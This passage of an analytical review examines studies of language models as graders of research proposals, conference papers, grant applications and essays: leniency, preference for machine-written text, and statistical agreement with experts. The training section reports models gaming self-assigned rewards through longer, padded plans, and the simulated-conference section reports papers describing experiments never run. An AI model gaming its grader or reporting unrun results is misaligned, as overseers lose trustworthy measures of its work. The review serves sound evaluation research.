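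Claude scored the Claude proposals 0.38 points below the ChatGPT ones. That doesn't show that it is hard on its own family, because the ChatGPT proposals may have been better. The other grader provides a comparison, since it scored the Claude proposals 0.50 points lower. The own-family effect is the difference:

(4.25 − 4.63) − (4.16 − 4.66) = −0.38 + 0.50 = 0.12.

If neither grader favoured its own family, the result would be zero. The 0.12 is the total for both graders, or 0.06 each on average, which is about a fifteenth of Claude's 0.89. Nearly all of the bias is therefore a preference for machine-written text. Both graders are newer than the models that wrote the proposals, so the calculation measures same-family preference, not strict self-preference. It also does not detect preferences that the two graders share. Both scored the ChatGPT proposals highest, while the human reviewers scored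 them lowest.

### Scores on each part of the rubric

This table shows how much higher each reviewer scored the machine proposals than the human ones.

| Part of the rubric | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Choice of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

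The human reviewers preferred the experts' methods, and subtracting their gap from each model's leaves a bias on methods of 0.84 for Claude and 1.01 for ChatGPT. The same subtraction gives 0.65 and 0.74 on feasibility, so the adjusted bias is larger on methods than on feasibility, although Liu and colleagues describe it as weakest on methods. The bias therefore affects methods, the part of the rubric that depends most on knowing the science, as well as presentation.

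The averages imply that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave 23 of the 24 machine proposals full marks for clarity, so its clarity scores could barely separate good proposals from excellent ones.

The study prints all four proposals for one project, on whether certain fields could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. The human reviewers scored the human plan above the machine ones, and the model graders scored it below them. The human plan takes 12 to 16 weeks, from deriving the equations to testing whether the solution is stable, and has no fallback. ChatGPT's plan takes 20 months and ends with a step for "risk mitigation & dissemination" that names an alternative theory, a journal and a conference. Under the rubric, only plans that clearly address risks and contingencies can get the top mark for feasibility, so a grader that follows the wording literally has a reason to prefer ChatGPT's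 plan. This could explain part of the gap between the human and model scores, although the study did not test it.

### Guessing who wrote each proposal

The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the machine proposals and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. They suspected a model when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or gave round-number timelines. Citations, odd jargon and a narrow scope suggested a person. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 mentioned similar clues and were right about all 32 proposals.

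Asking a grader who wrote a proposal might change the score it then gives. To test this, the researchers had Codex 5.5 Pro, another OpenAI system, score every proposal first and guess the authors afterwards. It still gave the machine proposals 4.51 and the human ones 3.50, so the question about authorship did not cause the gap. The grader may still have recognised machine text without being asked.

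Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, recognised only 67% of the machine proposals and had a smaller gap between its scores, which were 4.24 and 3.72. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as roughly a point for all four models, but Sonnet's is about half a point. We would expect a weaker preference if recognition contributes to it, but Sonnet differs from the other models in too many ways for this comparison to show that it does.

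The human reviewers guessed who wrote each proposal before scoring it, and the study had no control in which they scored first. If they marked down text they thought was machine-written, part of the 0.89 reflects their bias rather than Claude's.

### What eight projects can support

The model graders scored the machine proposals higher than the human proposal on all eight projects. If each project were a coin toss, all eight would favour the same side only once in 128 times, so the direction of the graders' preference is fairly secure. The human reviewers favoured the human proposal on five projects and the machine ones on three.

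The size of the gap is much less certain. Claude's scores for the eight human proposals have a standard deviation of 0.61, so their average has a standard error of 0.61/√8, or about 0.22. The true gap could be half a point or well over a point. The same-family effect of 0.12 is smaller than the standard error of any of the four averages used to calculate it, so the study can't distinguish a small same-family preference from none.

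The result also depends on how much effort each expert put into their proposal. The human proposal for the black-hole project scored only 2.4, and the machine proposals had their largest lead on that project. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the machine proposals' lead over it. Much of this correlation comes from how the lead is calculated, as the machine score minus the human score. If every machine proposal had the same score, the correlation would be exactly −1.

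The four human reviewers also co-wrote the study. They did not see the writers' names, but they knew the purpose of the test, and some of their clues pointed to a particular institute. Before the review, the researchers had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human proposals with minimal changes. This probably made those proposals look more like machine text, so it more likely narrowed the graders' gap than widened it.

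Each grader normally saw all 32 proposals in one prompt, so its scores may reflect comparisons between them. Changing the order of the proposals made no significant difference to the scores. The proposals were far shorter than real grant applications, and nobody scored the novelty of the ideas.

### Whether style alone can change a score

The human and machine proposals differed in both style and substance. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took ideas from 600 conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one to be wordier, grander or more confident, or to put more stress on its novelty or usefulness. Other versions changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful content.

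When two versions differed in substance, graders scored the sound idea above the hollow or flawed one only 50.4% of the time. Ties count as failures, so this isn't quite the same as guessing. When the sound idea was worded plainly and the weak one persuasively, graders scored the sound idea higher 55.4% of the time.

Ji and colleagues then trained a helper model to identify each text's style and generate instructions for the grader on what to discount. The two figures rose to 75.9% and 89.9%. This suggests that graders can do better with help discounting the wording, although the helper's description may also have contained clues about which versions were weak.

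Changing only the style moved scores by an average of 0.57 points, counting increases and decreases alike, so random variation between scores adds to the figure. The experiment makes style a plausible cause of the preference for machine-written proposals. It can't show that people would be unaffected by the same style changes, because it compares the graders' scores with the intended quality of each version, not with human scores.

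### How much experts agree about research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), an influential early test, found little agreement between model graders and experts, but the experts barely agreed with each other. For the study, 49 researchers in language processing each wrote an idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all of the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews. They rated the machine ideas more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10), but there was no clear difference in overall score.

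To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put an idea in the same group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts, research ideas | 56.1% |
| Reviewers, papers at the NeurIPS 2021 conference | 66.0% |
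| Reviewers, language-model papers at the ICLR 2024 conference | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs of ideas | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring ideas directly | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring ideas directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs of ideas | 45.0% |
| Reviewer program from the AI Scientist project | 43.3% |

Si and colleagues concluded that models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably, but the sample is too small to rank the graders. There were about 130 distinct ideas, so the top and bottom quarters together hold about 65, and each grader's figure has a margin of error of around 12 points. None of these figures is clearly different from guessing or from the experts' 56.1%.

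The comparison also slightly favoured the models. The researchers checked them against the average of all of an idea's reviews, but checked the experts against only half of the reviews, which give a less steady average.

In an earlier trial on conference papers rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs, so the researchers chose it to rank the machine ideas. It scored only 53.3% on new ideas, so success with papers is weak evidence that a grader can judge proposals.

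Si and colleagues also warned that a model grader might be "trading variance for bias" even if it agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The model may be more consistent only because it relies on the same misleading feature every time.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the experts' reviews predicted good research. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher than the machine ones. A grader that perfectly matched the original reviews would therefore have been a poor guide to which ideas worked.

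### Matching one expert or the average of two

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, October 2026), which presents a system for writing research proposals, gives a more favourable view of model graders. Two experts and five models scored 50 proposals from nine systems on the same criteria. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best models' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The researchers conclude that model graders are a reasonable substitute for expert assessment.

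These correlations are not like for like. Each expert's score contains some error, and averaging two scores cancels part of it. The average is therefore easier to match than one person's score. Suppose that the experts' errors are independent and about equal in size. If r is the correlation between two experts, a third expert of the same quality should have a correlation with their average of

r / √((1 + r)/2) = 0.56 / √0.78 ≈ 0.63.

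The graders fall a little short of this. Applying the same formula in reverse converts their correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 into about 0.45 to 0.52 against a single expert, compared with 0.56 between experts. The difference is small, and 50 proposals are too few to establish it, because a correlation of 0.56 in a sample of that size is compatible with true values from roughly 0.35 to 0.7. The graders could be somewhat worse than another expert or just as good.

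All 50 proposals were machine-written, so a grader that added a point to all machine-written text would have the same correlations. This check therefore could not have detected the bias in the Kavli IPMU study.

The researchers measured whether graders favoured systems built on their own model family. They calculated how far a grader's score for such a system exceeded the other graders' average, then subtracted the grader's general leniency.

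By this measure, Qwen3.6-27B had almost no preference for its own family, and less than Claude Opus 4.8 had for its own. This matters particularly because Qwen3.6-27B was both the main grader and the base model for the trained version of IdeaScientist. The measure can't detect a preference that all five graders shared.

### Training models on self-graded research plans

Small grading errors matter more when a model is trained on the scores. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with an unchanged copy of the same model as the grader. For each research goal, another model had extracted a ten-item rubric from a published paper. Only the grader was given the rubric. It could count an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having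 no overlooked flaws. The training reward was the share of items met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

The researchers had found that models small enough for them to run were often too lenient, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. Its scores still became unreliable. They rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader that wasn't used to compute the reward. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the Qwen grader to score them too highly. Its scores for cost-efficiency also rose while Claude's fell. The researchers kept the version of the trained model from step 100.

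They then had 25 machine-learning experts compare the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training on self-assigned grades. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted for each judgment. Overall, they preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original. But the trained model's plans won only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility and 43.7% on clarity of execution. The low feasibility result fits Claude's warning about cost.

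The IdeaScientist researchers also used Qwen3.6-27B as a grader while training a system built on the same model. The reward combined the grader's scores with comparisons to published work. The reward for each of the system's three parts rose by about ten points out of 100, but the overall score of the finished proposals rose only from 73.5 to 74.6. In a blind comparison, human annotators preferred the trained system slightly more often than the untrained one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

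The researchers tried an alternative reward, for which the grader judged whether each part of an idea was better than the published version. The model learned to write longer, more elaborate answers, and the reward rose sharply before repeatedly collapsing. The researchers went back to absolute scoring.

### Expert checks of the grades

Goel and colleagues also compared three larger graders with the majority of the three experts. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

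| Grader | Same preferred plan as the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5 and Gemini look almost equal by percentage, but not by kappa. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts usually preferred the trained model's plan, so a grader that nearly always chose it would often agree with them even if it judged plans poorly. Gemini's figures imply a chance agreement of about 64%, so its agreement corrected for chance is (0.739 − 0.643)/(1 − 0.643) = 0.27. The percentages have margins of error of 9 to 11 points, so even GPT-5's lead over Gemini is uncertain.

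Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores the researchers had used to decide when to stop training, agreed least with the experts. Its divergence from the Qwen grader therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts would have preferred the earlier plans. The experts saw only the version from step 100. The published check also has no results for the Qwen grader, so we don't know how well the scores used to train the model matched expert judgment.

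The model graders were much stricter than the experts on individual rubric items. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' judgments that a plan failed an item, but with only 22% to 49% of the judgments that a plan met one. GPT-5 matched the experts best on which plan was better but worst on whether plans met the rubric.

The experts tended to pass items that a plan addressed imperfectly, so part of this difference may come from how the experts and the models treated partial success. All of these plans were machine-written, like the proposals that model graders overrated in the Kavli IPMU study. Model graders can thus be more generous than experts to machine-written text under a short five-point rubric and harsher under a demanding list of requirements.

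## Papers and grant applications: model scores against reviewers' scores

Conferences and research funders hold thousands of scores from human reviewers. Researchers can have a model score the same papers or applications and compare the results on a much larger scale than a blind experiment allows. But nobody controlled who reviewed what, which reviewers used a model, or how good the papers were. Most of these studies use scores from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

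### Higher scores for weaker papers

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers submitted to the ICLR 2023 conference and 450 submitted to NeurIPS 2022. To prevent generous marking, they told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each score on the scale, one that every human reviewer had given that score. The model's average score was still 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers.

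The excess was largest for weak papers. For ICLR papers that human reviewers scored 3.5 on average, the model's scores averaged 2.48 points higher. For papers that reviewers scored 7.5 on average, the model's scores averaged 0.34 points lower. The model's average therefore rose only from about 6.0 to about 7.2 as the human average rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

Part of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased grader. Some papers with an average of 3.5 happened to get harsh reviewers, and some with 7.5 got lenient ones, so a new reviewer would tend to score the first group higher and the second group lower. But this effect raises some scores and lowers others, so it doesn't explain why the model's average over all the papers is more than a point higher than the reviewers'.

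Zhu and colleagues also report that the model scored 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers high enough to accept. That count depends on a low threshold of 5.0, which they chose because at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had a higher human average. A 5 at ICLR is normally a vote to reject. In their data, the model gave 5 or less to about 18% of all the ICLR papers, or roughly 180. Even if all of those were rejected papers, the model gave a 6 or an 8 to more than 60% of the rejected papers.

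The wording of the prompt greatly affected the model's scores. The table shows how the scores for the ICLR papers changed when the researchers removed the example papers and when they told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee.

| Prompt | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Score of 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With example papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
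| Without example papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Most critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The harsh prompt brought the model's average score close to the human average, but the model then gave nearly three-quarters of the papers the same score and was no better at telling them apart.

Some of the human reviews may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data, because they were public years before its release. The researchers asked the model whether it recognized each paper and discarded its review if the answer was yes, but models' answers to that question are unreliable. Training on the human reviews would probably have brought its scores closer to theirs, so the model may be even more lenient with papers that weren't in its training data. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a larger analysis in which 11,000 machine-written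 reviews similarly gave higher and less varied scores than human reviewers did.

### Newer models on newer papers

Some newer models are not lenient. In August 2026, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers from ICLR 2026 (*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*). They chose 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks, the highest of the three categories, and matched the groups by topic. The models' training data predated the submissions. The table shows the median score on a scale from 0 to 10.

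| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini gave higher scores than people did to rejected papers, posters and papers selected for talks. Claude and GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from people on rejected papers or posters, but gave lower scores than people did to the papers selected for talks. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none clearly separated talks from posters.

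The human reviewers had an advantage on that last test because the conference used their scores to choose papers for talks. Each human figure was also an average of several scores, while each model gave a single score in steps of two points, which makes small differences harder to detect. The published test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers better than the stated 300, so the tests may have been less sensitive than they would be with 300 papers.

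Some of the "human" scores may also have come from models. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector's estimate that about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by models. Such reviews could have made model scores look closer to human scores than they are.

### Praise and criticism in written reviews

A generous score and effusive wording are different things, and there is less evidence about the wording. Zhu and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the lists of strengths and weaknesses:

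valence = (uses in strengths − uses in weaknesses) / (uses in strengths + uses in weaknesses).

A word used 90 times in strengths and 10 times in weaknesses scores (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. The score shows whether a word appears mainly in praise or in criticism, not how strong it is, so "good" and "groundbreaking" would score the same if both appeared only in strengths. GPT-5-mini's praise relied on a small set of words such as "well-motivated", "novel" and "contribution", while human reviewers used a wider vocabulary. However, human reviewers praised novelty in 29% of the strengths they listed, compared with 17% for the model. The model's praise was therefore more formulaic, but not clearly more effusive.

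A critical tone doesn't guarantee a strict score. GPT-5-mini scored papers more than a point higher than people did, even though it was prompted to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths.

The models and the human reviewers also criticised different things. Unclear presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses people listed and 5% of those GPT-5-mini listed, possibly because the model can follow badly written text more easily. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison, the models more often criticised papers for lacking comparisons with existing methods, while people more often mentioned the cost of computing. But "computational" was one of the words typical of GPT-5-mini's criticism, so the difference over computing may not hold for every model.

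### Leniency that looks like a preference for machine text

A grader that is too generous only to weak papers can seem to favour machine-assisted ones if more of those are weak. Suppose human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and strong papers a 7, while a model gives weak papers a 5 and strong papers a 7, whoever wrote them. If eight of ten machine-assisted papers are weak but only two of ten human-written papers are, the model's scores exceed the reviewers' by an average of 1.6 points for machine-assisted papers and 0.4 points for human-written ones.

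| Papers | Weak | Strong | Human average | Model average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Human-written | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.6 | +0.4 |

The model adds two points to every weak paper and none to any strong one. More of the machine-assisted papers are weak, which entirely explains the apparent 1.2-point preference for them.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this problem in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. It estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and classed a paper or review as machine-assisted if that share was above 15%. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 were as follows:

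| Papers | Human-written reviews | Machine-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Machine-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Machine-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to papers with and without machine assistance, and the gap was 0.38 points larger for machine-assisted papers. Controlling for research area barely changed this figure (0.376).

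The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, which removes differences in quality between papers. The data included 10,945 papers with at least one machine-assisted review and one unassisted review. Scores in the machine-assisted reviews were higher on average, by 0.340 points for machine-assisted papers and 0.244 points for the others. The apparent preference, which is the difference between those two figures, had fallen to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

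Next, they sorted the papers by the score each had received from one randomly chosen human reviewer, whose review they left out of the comparison. Machine-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous to papers that this reviewer had given 3 or less, but hardly more generous to better papers. About 52% of the machine-assisted papers were in that lowest band, compared with 28% of the others. Leniency towards weak papers would create an apparent preference of about 0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28) = 0.11 points, enough to explain the remaining 0.096.

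When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, they found no significant preference in any quality band. This result isn't conclusive, because the three upper bands contained only 66, 65 and 29 machine-assisted papers. Comparing different papers within a band did show a significant preference of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality. But the bands rely on a single human review, which is a rough measure, so papers in the same band may still differ in quality. Comparing reviews of the same paper is therefore the better test. Most of the apparent preference disappears once quality is taken into account, but there may still be a small one for middling papers.

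### Reviews written entirely by a model

Reviewers who used a model could change its score or use the model only for wording. To test a model alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Nearly all its scores were 6 or 7, whatever the paper's quality. They were higher than the human scores in every quality band, especially for the weakest papers.

GPT-4o scored machine-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than people did and other papers 1.62 points higher. This 0.63-point difference doesn't establish that GPT-4o prefers machine-assisted papers, because a grader that gave every paper 6.5 would produce the same figures if the human averages were 4.25 and 4.88. In a separate sample of accepted papers, where the two groups were closer in quality, the difference was −0.04.

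The same model was too harsh on a different task. The researchers gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It accepted 19% of the papers, all of which the conference had also accepted. The conference's own acceptance rate was 47%.

### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, a simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), machine-written papers scored higher than human-written ones. Leniency towards weak papers can narrow the gap between their scores and those of strong papers, but it can't reverse it. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. Another DeepSeek system then reviewed all of them, playing the reviewers, the authors replying to them and the committee member who sums up.

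The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs, the human-written one scored higher in 26%, and the rest were ties. The averages were close, at 6.21 and 5.94, but 78% of the machine-written papers reached the acceptance threshold of 6, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also gave the machine-written papers higher averages in a smaller test, so a preference for DeepSeek's own text can't fully explain the difference.

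The machine papers might have been better, so Li and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs without knowing who had written each paper. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3%). The researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin, which probably made those papers less convincing.

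This check supports the claim of bias, but it is small. The researchers also picked the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the model's mistakes are probably concentrated, so the result doesn't show how often the model was wrong across all 100 pairs. Three of the 13 people were co-authors of the study, and six had never reviewed a paper.

A more basic problem is that the machine-written papers described experiments nobody had run. The system predicted the results to save time and computing, then wrote them up. No conference should accept such a paper, so in one sense every high score was a mistake. But neither a model nor a person could have reliably told from the text alone that the experiments were never run.

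The researchers also had a model rephrase the human papers without changing their content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the gap between the human and machine papers. Clearer wording may merit a somewhat higher score, but the rephrased papers contained no new evidence. More words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation" in the abstract went with lower scores for human-written papers but higher scores for machine-written ones.

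These results fit the Kavli IPMU study, in which model graders scored machine-written proposals higher than human-written ones, although people rated the two about equally. They are also compatible with the results of Sharma and colleagues. In that study, the machine-assisted papers mostly reported research done by people. A preference for machine-written text could be strong when a model has written the whole paper and too weak to detect when it has written only part.

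### Grant applications

Funders rarely release rejected applications. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. They had to work in a secure system without internet access, so they could use only small and medium-sized models. The best was Gemma 3 27B. Its score for each application was the average of ten runs with varied prompts.

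All six models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, in a narrower range. In one funding round, the reviewers' average was 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's average was 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The researchers therefore compared only how the models and the experts ranked the applications. The table shows the average rank correlations, first for the outside reviewers and then for members of the panels that made the final choice.

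| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma and one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two experts | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Gemma matched a single reviewer's scores somewhat less well (0.19) than another reviewer did (0.24). Its 0.26 with the reviewers' average can't be compared directly with that 0.24 because, as with the IdeaScientist scores, an average is easier to match. If someone used Gemma to choose the better of two applications, the choice would match the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time.

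The panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring the applications themselves, which makes their agreement less impressive. Gemma was given only two sections of each application, without the details of costs or the applicants' experience, so it would probably do better with the full text than it did in the study.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found similar agreement between models' and experts' scores on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation was 0.22, and the highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B when it was given only the title and summary. Giving the models the full proposal didn't improve the results, so the researchers call the scores "pattern-based guesses" and not real evaluations. The models' scores correlated more with one another (0.34) than with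 the experts' scores, so the models probably shared some preferences that the experts did not.

Two expert panels separately scored 26 of the Swedish applications, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62. This is much higher than the agreement between UK reviewers, but with so few applications the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### What past scores can show about quality

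Low agreement between reviewers limits how well any grader can appear to perform. Suppose that reviewers are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24. One reviewer's scores would then correlate at √0.24, or about 0.49, with the average of a very large number of reviewers, so even a grader that predicted that average perfectly would reach only 0.49 when checked against one reviewer. A low correlation with a single reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a grader is bad.

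Accept-or-reject decisions are inconsistent too. In an experiment at NeurIPS that Zhu and colleagues cite, a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first one accepted. A grader's measured agreement with such decisions therefore depends partly on which committee each paper happened to get.

Even the average of many reviewers can be wrong. Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997 that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores on the Swedish applications. A grader that reproduced those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias. A project's results aren't a simple alternative to reviewers' scores either, because a sensible vaccine project may fail from side effects that nobody could have foreseen, as Thelwall and colleagues point out.

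Past scores are more useful for measuring leniency. Random differences between reviewers largely cancel out over 1,441 papers, so the excess of 1.16 points is good evidence that GPT-5-mini was more generous than the reviewers. The excess can't show that the reviewers' standard was right, but it is still an error if a conference wants a model's scores to mean the same as its reviewers' scores.

### When experts also prefer the machine's text

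A model's preference for machine-written text can match expert opinion. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared machine-written and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve their drafts. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

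Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper, one from the instructions given to the experts and one from a tailored prompt with web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then compared the machine reviews with the human ones. King and Worthington report that it ranked the machine review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area of reviewing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors, who judged a sample without knowing who had written each review, also preferred the machine review in the large majority of cases.

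The editors' choices suggest that much of GPT-5.5's preference for the machine reviews was deserved, though its verdicts alone could have been read as a bias toward machine-written text. A check of the reviews against the papers also suggests this, since the machine reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. To test whether GPT-5.5 was responding to style alone, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the model's style. They report that the machine reviews won on every criterion they measured.

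These results are about the usefulness of comments, not the accuracy of scores. The service told its reviewers to focus on helping the author rather than on whether the paper was good enough for a journal. King and Worthington did not test whether the machine's comments led to better papers.

Other comparisons of written reviews had more mixed results. King and Worthington cite two studies. In one, of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated machine reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. For *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each criticism in a review separately. In a comparison of full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

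## How generous grading is measured: rater statistics and planted errors

A grader whose scores are too high on average may be adding about the same amount to every score, compressing the range of scores so that weak work gains most, or missing errors that should lower the score. You can't tell which from the average alone. Suppose people give a careful summary of a drug trial a 4. They give it a 2 if "reduced symptoms" is changed to "cures the disease", and they give a 1 to a summary that leaves out the result.

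| | Careful summary | Same summary with the overclaim | Summary without the result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Grader with a constant offset | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Grader with scale compression | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.17 |
| Grader that misses the error | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |

A straight line tells the offset and the compression apart. If h is the human score and g is the grader's, then roughly

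g = a + b × h.

The grader with the offset has b = 1 and a = 1, so it adds a point to every score. The compressing grader has b = 0.5 and a = 2, so it shrinks a two-point difference between summaries to one point. No line fits the scores of the grader that misses the error, because it is right about two summaries and wrong about one. To catch it, we have to compare the scores for the two versions of the careful summary. People take off two points for the overclaim, but this grader takes off none.

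### Twelve graders and trained human raters

Exam researchers have long measured how human markers differ, and they call a marker's general harshness "severity". In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied their statistics to twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores.

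The models graded student essays, not scientific summaries. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, scored from 0 to 1000 as the sum of five criteria, and 1,400 English essays on four tasks. Two trained raters had independently scored every English essay, which is a better reference than most studies of summaries have. Each model scored each essay three times. Only eleven models graded the English essays, because Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through.

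On the Portuguese essays, one model was more generous than the human markers and eleven were harsher. The table shows four of the twelve.

| Grader | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most generous and the harshest grader were 219 points apart, but all twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation would not have seen how generous or harsh it was. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it. If those markers were lenient, the models look harsher than they are, but the 219-point spread between models is unaffected.

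On the English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the task. The highest and lowest of the eleven models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, since eleven graders will usually span a wider range than two. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. All eleven models were harsher than the raters on all four tasks.

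The audit also used a standard model from exam research, the many-facet Rasch model, which places essays, graders and criteria on one scale. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τₖ,

where P(k) is the probability that the grader gives score k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the grader's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Llama 3.3 70B had a severity of −0.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of 2.34, a difference of 2.72. For the same essay and criterion, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores were therefore e^2.72, or about 15, times as high with Llama.

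Differences in severity made up 17% of the variation in the Portuguese scores, and random changes between repeated runs made up 8%. Averaging more runs reduces only the random variation.

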